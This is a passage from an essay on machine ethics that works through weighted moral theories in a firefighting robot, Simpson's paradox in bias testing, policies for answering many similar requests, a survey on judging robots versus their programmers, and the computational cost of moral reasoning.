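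In one thought experiment, a small firefighting robot called FROBO is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin, which could save many diabetics if the blockade continues. The right room contains an unconscious patient. FROBO can deal with the fire in only one room. It combines act utilitarianism with two-level utilitarianism, under which an agent follows established rules and calculates consequences only where no rule applies. The two-level theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but no rule for the insulin.

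FROBO multiplies each theory's score for an act by the theory's weight and adds the results. The weights start at 0.6 for act utilitarianism and 0.4 for two-level utilitarianism. FROBO's computer is too weak to predict whether the blockade will end, so for each act it multiplies a theory's weight by 0.1 if the score came from a calculation and by 1 if it came from a rule. It then rescales the weights for that act to add up to 1. For the insulin, both scores came from calculations, so the weights fall to 0.06 and 0.04, and rescaling returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. For the patient, only the act-utilitarian score came from a calculation, so the weights are 0.06 and 0.4 before rescaling and about 0.13 and 0.87 after it.

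| | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Score from act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Score from two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Total with the original weights | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Total with the adjusted weights | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories rank saving the insulin above saving the patient, yet the adjusted total favours saving the patient. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one act above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that both adjustment methods they define can produce such violations.

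They don't regard this as a problem, because they consider it a variation on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data reverses when we pool the parts. Suppose a judge gives thieves with her own accent an average of 5 years for a first offence and 8 for a later one, and gives other thieves 5.5 and 8.5. If 10 of the 30 thieves with her accent are first offenders, their overall average is 7 years. If 20 of the 30 other thieves are first offenders, their overall average is 6.5. The judge seems more lenient to the other thieves overall, although she gives them longer average sentences for both first and later offences.

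The comparison may count against Szabo and Modgil's conclusion. In the sentencing example, we should trust the separate figures, because the pooled ones mainly reflect how many first offenders each group had. In FROBO's case, the separate figures are the two theories' scores, and both favour the insulin.

The calculation is also odd. FROBO adjusted the weights because it couldn't trust its predictions about the insulin, but the insulin's total is 2.2 both before and after. The patient wins only because the new weights reduce the effect of act utilitarianism's score of 0 for saving him. It seems more natural to lower the insulin's scores. If there is an even chance that the blockade will end and make the insulin unimportant, we might halve them to 0.5 and 2. With the original weights, the insulin then gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1, and the patient still gets 1.2. The patient wins again, but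 saving him now scores higher than the insulin under two-level utilitarianism, so we haven't overruled a ranking that both theories share.

The verdict also depends on how FROBO's designers describe the acts. The rule about saving lives doesn't cover the insulin because they describe that act as saving medicine. If they described it as saving the lives of diabetics, the rule would cover both rooms. With the same scores, two-level utilitarianism would have a weight of 0.87 for both acts, and saving the insulin would score higher, at about 3.61 to 2.61. Szabo and Modgil could answer that the insulin saves lives only if the blockade lasts. This is a good reason for the narrower description, but the designers have to think of it before they can give the robot its rule.

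Keeping contexts apart when we test a machine has better support. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to reduce one kind of bias makes others worse. The pooled results showed no such effect, but separating them by context revealed significant harm in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. A test of sentencing advice should similarly report first offences and later ones separately. Somebody still has to choose the categories, and a careless choice can hide a bias. For example, if we separated thieves by whether the judge thought them remorseful, the comparison would not show her failure to recognise remorse in thieves with some accents.

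### Choosing a policy for everyone who asks

A language model may get nearly the same request from thousands of people, and it often can't tell their motives apart. Its designers can therefore ask how it should answer all of them. This widens the description from a single reply to a practice of replying.

Suppose 1,000 judges ask a model to draft reasons for giving an offender the minimum sentence. In 950 cases the judge has a good reason to be lenient, and in 50 she is doing a favour for someone she likes. Let each honest draft be worth 1 and each draft that disguises a favour be a loss of 30:

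| Policy | Honest drafts | Disguised favours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write the draft | 950 | 50 | 950 − 1,500 = −550 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First require the judge to explain how she has sentenced similar offenders | 900 | 10 | 900 − 300 = 600 |

Requiring an explanation is the best of these policies, even though it deters some honest judges. If a disguised favour counted as a loss of only 1, always writing the draft would be better, scoring 900 against 890. The model can't make this comparison from a single request, which is most likely honest.

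The question "What if everyone did this?" is usually hypothetical when a person asks it, but for the model it is closer to a prediction, because the model will answer everyone. Its designers must decide which requests count as the same, much as Kantians had to decide what belongs in a maxim. If only identically worded messages count, a policy may cover just one judge. If every request for help with a legal document counts, it will also cover people who have no offenders to compare. A dishonest judge who knows where the line is can word her request to fall outside it. An honest judge whom the policy deters might fairly complain that the model has refused her because of what other people might do.

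Designing such a policy is also an act, and people may not judge it as they judge the machine's behaviour. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, told 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Unless someone diverts it, all four will die, and if someone does, it will kill one miner on a side rail. Each participant judged one of four cases:

| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | They should divert it |
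|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Chen and Xie found no significant difference between the repairman and the robot, but participants were less willing to approve when the story mentioned the engineers. They suggest that people may hold programmers to stricter standards because programmers have time to think. However, participants who judged the programmed robot approved about as often as those who judged the engineers, so mentioning the engineers seems to have been enough to lower approval, even when the question wasn't about them. The 13-point gap between the robot and the engineers in judgements of what they should do is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 8-point gap between the repairman and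 the engineers could be.

Changing "a robot" to "a robot that engineers had programmed" changes little except the description, since every robot has a programmer and most people know it. If people still judge the two differently, a designer who wants a machine to act as people think it should will get different answers depending on whether her question mentions the programming. The experiment doesn't show which answer she should use. It also concerned a single train, so it doesn't show how people would judge a policy for thousands of different requests.

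### The cost of considering more

Each of these methods requires more computation or more of the user's time. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, analyse this cost in terms of breadth and depth. Breadth, *b*, is the number of parties and relationships that a reasoner represents separately. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead for which it works out the consequences. They assume that the cost is

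αb + βbH^p

where α, β and p are constants. If all three are 1 and the reasoner can afford a cost of 60, then a reasoner with a breadth of 5 can look 11 steps ahead, since 5 + 5 × 11 = 60. With a breadth of 20, it can look only 2 steps ahead. Breadth counts parties rather than descriptions, but a new description often brings in new parties. "Treated him more lightly than others" adds the other thieves, and "let him out in time to steal again" adds a future victim.

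Kanwal and colleagues illustrate both limits with a small simulation of an online network. It has two extremists, two moderates, and a "connector" who links the extremists to the moderates. A moderator can impose sanctions on the extremists alone or on the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarization at once but cause resentment, which spreads slowly. The values below are all negative because they measure harm, so the number closer to zero is better:

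| Steps considered | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks only two steps ahead will impose sanctions on the connector too, because the resentment won't have spread by then. Looking ten steps ahead corrects the mistake. But if the moderator's program puts the extremists and the connector into one group and has to treat everyone in a group alike, it can't choose the best option, imposing sanctions on the extremists alone, however far ahead it looks.

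Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers in this simulation, so it shows what can happen rather than how often it does. They also show that a less detailed description can be good enough: a program that uses three groups (extremists, connector and moderates) keeps the best option without representing all five people separately. Similarly, a sentencing program that represents every offender only as "a thief" can't give a shorter sentence to the one who was caring for a dying parent. It could if it had a separate category for carers, and it wouldn't need categories for birthdays or hair colour. But its designers would have to know that caring for a parent matters before they chose the categories.
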